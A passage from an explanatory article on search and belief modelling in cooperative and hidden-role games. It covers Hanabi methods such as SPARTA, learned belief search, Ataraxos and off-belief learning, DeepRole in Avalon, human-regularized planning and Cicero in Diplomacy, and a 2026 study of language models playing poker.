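| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 seconds) | 24.48 (47 seconds) |
| 6 | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 seconds) | 24.76 (42 seconds) |
| 7 | 23.67 | ran out of memory | 24.26 (58 seconds) |

The learned belief kept most of the benefit, and the computation it needed hardly changed as the hands grew. It still has to be accurate, though. With 24 hours for all training, the best split was about 18 hours for the policy and six for the belief network. Training the policy for longer made it stronger on its own but left too little time to train the belief network.

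When both players used learned belief search, the average score fell from 24.48 to 24.34, because the network had learned its beliefs from a partner who did not search. But in Sokota and colleagues' tests, Ataraxos, whose search makes a limited change to the network's policy, scored 24.45 without search, 24.61 when one player searched and 24.65 when both did. This is probably because a partner who stays close to the original policy does not make the learned beliefs too inaccurate.

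All these searches change one action at a time and assume that the players follow the agreed policy afterwards. They can therefore miss changes that help only in combination, such as a new signal and a new response to it. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) instead retrained the policy network during the game for both players at once, using hands sampled from the public belief. With only two hint tokens, this method scored perfectly in 31% of games, compared with 27% for SPARTA. In the ordinary game, their results were too close to show which was better.

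### Two-player Hanabi scores

The table gives average scores out of 25, with standard errors for the results that used search. The SPARTA row comes from Hu and colleagues' tests with their largest policy network, which they also used for learned belief search.

| Method | Policy alone | With search | Computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAD | 23.92 | | 16.3 billion training steps |
| SPARTA | 24.42 | 24.66 ± 0.01 | 364 seconds per game |
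| Learned belief search | 24.42 | 24.62 ± 0.01 | 69 seconds per game |
| Retraining during play | 24.23 | 24.62 ± 0.03 | 180 seconds per move |
| Ataraxos | 24.45 | 24.65 ± 0.01 | three days of training on one graphics card |

BAD's score here includes zero points for any game lost through three mistakes, the same rule Hu and colleagues use. Its score of 24.17 instead includes the points earned in those games, and BAD was trained under that more generous rule.

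Sokota and colleagues report a statistically significant new record, but the evidence for the two-player game is weak. Ataraxos scores only 1.1 standard errors above the 24.62 they compare it with, from Fickinger and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues had already reported 24.66 for SPARTA. Ataraxos is better described as matching the best earlier result with much less computing power. Sokota and colleagues say it uses two orders of magnitude less than Fickinger and colleagues' method.

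Search helps more when there are more players. In five-player Hanabi, Ataraxos achieved a perfect score in 27% of games without search and 58% when every player searched. Two-player games leave little room for improvement, since even players who cheat by looking at their own cards average only about 24.9.

### Off-belief learning and new partners

These scores all come from programs playing with copies of themselves, which share the same conventions. Suppose a BAD player has a new partner who hints red only to identify a red card. The BAD player responds by playing its own newest card, which at the start of the game is a mistake 70% of the time. The rules don't favour red over blue as the signal to play, so even a second training run of the same program could settle on different colours.

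*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) removes such private conventions by changing how a program interprets the past. The program evaluates each action *a* at an information set *I* by

$$Q(a \mid I) = \sum_{h \in I} P_{\pi_0}(h \mid I)\; Q_{\pi_1}(h, a).$$

The first factor is the probability of history *h* if every past action had come from a fixed policy π₀. The second is the expected score if the player now takes *a* and everyone then follows π₁, the policy being learned. The program plans for partners who play well in future, but interprets their past actions as if they had come from π₀.

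If π₀ acts at random, a red hint has only its literal meaning. The newest card still has a 30% chance of being playable, so the program does not play it. At the start of the game, a hint that identifies a 1 still works, because all 1s are playable then.

The learned policy can then replace π₀ in another round of training. Players in the first round have good reason to give hints about playable cards, so players in the second round can infer that a hinted card is probably useful. Conventions return, but they develop from the literal meaning of hints instead of from accidents of training, so separate training runs tend to arrive at the same ones.

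After four rounds, the program averaged about 24.1 with a copy of itself and 23.8 with partners from separate training runs. The Simplified Action Decoder, a strong learning method from 2019, averaged about 24.0 and 2.5 in the same two settings. A high self-play score therefore barely predicts how well a program cooperates with an unfamiliar partner.

### DeepRole and the hidden roles in Avalon

Five-player Avalon has three loyal players and two spies. The spies know each other, and one of them is the Assassin. One loyal player, Merlin, also knows who the spies are, but the other two do not know who is on their side. Players take turns proposing a team for a mission, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If it passes, each team member secretly supports or sabotages the mission. The loyal side wins after three successful missions unless the Assassin then identifies Merlin, so Merlin has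 to guide the others without being too obvious.

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built a program called DeepRole for this game. Its public belief covers who holds which role. There are ten possible pairs of spies, two choices of Assassin within each pair and three choices of Merlin, which makes 60 assignments. This is far fewer than the possible hands in Hanabi, so DeepRole can store a probability for each one. The probability of an assignment *r* is

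$$b(r) \propto C(r) \prod_i p_i(r),$$

where *p*ᵢ(*r*) is the probability that player *i* would have acted as they did, given their role and knowledge under *r*. The factor *C*(*r*) is 0 if the assignment contradicts a mission result and 1 otherwise.

If a two-person mission fails, for example, at least one of its members must be a spy. This rules out the three possible spy pairs in which neither player was on the mission, leaving 42 of the 60 assignments. If those were equally likely, each team member would have a 57% chance of being a spy and each other player 29%, compared with 40% for everyone at the start. The votes and proposals shift these probabilities further.

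DeepRole combines this belief with CFR, using a limited lookahead and a value network as DeepStack does. Each player has 15 possible combinations of role and knowledge, and the network estimates a value for each one. CFR is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a five-player game, so the evidence for the method comes from its results in actual games.

Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole with people on an online Avalon site. The table compares DeepRole with a person in the same position and gives standard errors.

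| Other four players | Win rate of a person | Win rate of DeepRole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four people | 48.1% ± 1.2 | 60.0% ± 5.5 |
| Four copies of DeepRole | 38.8% ± 1.3 | 46.9% ± 0.6 |

DeepRole did better in both settings, but the first difference is only 2.1 standard errors because few games had a single copy of DeepRole among people. The second difference is much more certain, although it partly reflects how well the copies play with one another. DeepRole used only proposals, votes and mission results, not the chat.

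### Diplomacy and closeness to human play

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously. A player usually needs help to win, but promises are not binding. A program trained only by playing itself may rely on habits that people do not share, so it can misjudge its allies and enemies.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) addresses this by penalising a search for straying from a policy learned from human games. In Hanabi, it combined this penalty with SPARTA. The result predicted human moves as well as or slightly better than the imitation policy alone, and scored much higher in self-play. If τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose action *a* and *Q*(*a*) is its estimated value, the penalised policy is

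$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

A large λ keeps the player close to human habits, while a small λ makes its choices depend mostly on the estimated values. Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and a better one, worth 0.1 more, 10% of the time.

| λ | Probability of the better move |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% |

A single value of λ cannot describe both beginners and experts, so Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, treated λ as each player's hidden type. At each iteration, the planner draws a λ for every player from an assumed probability distribution, calculates their policies with the formula above, and updates its estimates of how good each action is against the other players. Its prediction for a player is a mixture over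 types. If λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01, for example, the planner expects the better move about 62% of the time. The program can play with a small λ itself while expecting most people to follow their habits more closely.

Two programs trained in this way played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, using a version of Diplomacy without messages. Both averaged more points than any person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

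Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, uses this kind of planning in full Diplomacy and adds a language model for negotiation. It first predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversation. The planner then adjusts these predictions to account for what each player stands to gain, so Cicero does not assume people will keep their word. Finally, it chooses its own moves and writes messages that fit the plan.

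In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It averaged 25.8% of the points per game, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. This was strong play in a game that requires cooperation with people, but it depended on negotiation as well as planning. The tournament without messages is better evidence for the planning method, though it does not show how much the hidden types contributed.

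### Language models at poker

Cicero's planner used explicit probabilities, and its language model worded the messages. A general-purpose language model can play a hidden-information game on its own by reasoning in text. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, tested eight such models against four conventional programs in Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em. Each match had 50 deals, which the players repeated with seats swapped. The table gives chips won over the 100 hands, with a big blind of two chips in limit hold'em.

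| Player | Leduc, against CFR+ | Limit hold'em, against Deep CFR | Limit hold'em, average of four matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −69 | −101 | −122 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −24 | −205 | −47 |
| GPT-4o | −8 | −167 | −71 |
| o4-mini | −8 | −117 | −42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on expert reasoning | −34 | −70 | −78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, using a solver | −3 | −5 | +45 |

A single match of this length is weak evidence. Bowling and colleagues' estimate of how long it takes to distinguish a small edge from luck in limit hold'em implies a standard deviation of about five big blinds per hand. Over 100 independent hands, the standard deviation of the total is about 100 chips, although repeating the deals with seats swapped should reduce it. The results are more convincing together, because all eight untrained models lost to the CFR-based program in both games.

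Dai and colleagues found three recurring problems in the models' written reasoning:

- The models relied on rules of thumb instead of working out ranges and the value of each action.
- They got facts wrong. GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be a weak hand and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning.
- Their actions contradicted their reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B correctly concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised.

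Dai and colleagues measured these problems by having GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 pieces of reasoning per model from 0 to 2. In Leduc, o4-mini scored 1.80 for avoiding rules of thumb, 1.56 for factual accuracy and 1.85 for acting on its own reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.53, 0.18 and 1.53. The samples were small and the grader was one of the models tested, but the researchers report high agreement with human graders.

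They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning and applied reinforcement learning with rewards based on CFR's regrets. In Leduc, the model's style of reasoning improved more than its accuracy. Its score for avoiding rules of thumb rose from 0.95 to 1.93, but its score for factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06.

Their second approach, ToolPoker, taught the same model to call a poker solver. A single call returns the recommended action, the hand's chance of winning and the likely ranges, which the model uses in its explanation. Training rewarded the model for choosing the solver's action and for using the tool correctly. ToolPoker nearly matched the CFR-based programs, and its reasoning scores were close to perfect. Because the solver supplied both the policy and the beliefs, the result shows that a small language model can learn to use a solver, but not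 whether it can work out ranges by itself.

All the language models in this study came out in 2024 or 2025, so its results don't show how well the models of late 2026 play. Public contests have used stronger models, but have not always played enough hands to rank them. In PokerBattle.ai, a five-day contest in October 2025, nine models played no-limit hold'em against one another. After about 3,800 hands, OpenAI's o3 had won the most, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Over a similar number of hands, Martin Sturc beat DeepStack through luck, although his estimated result was a loss.
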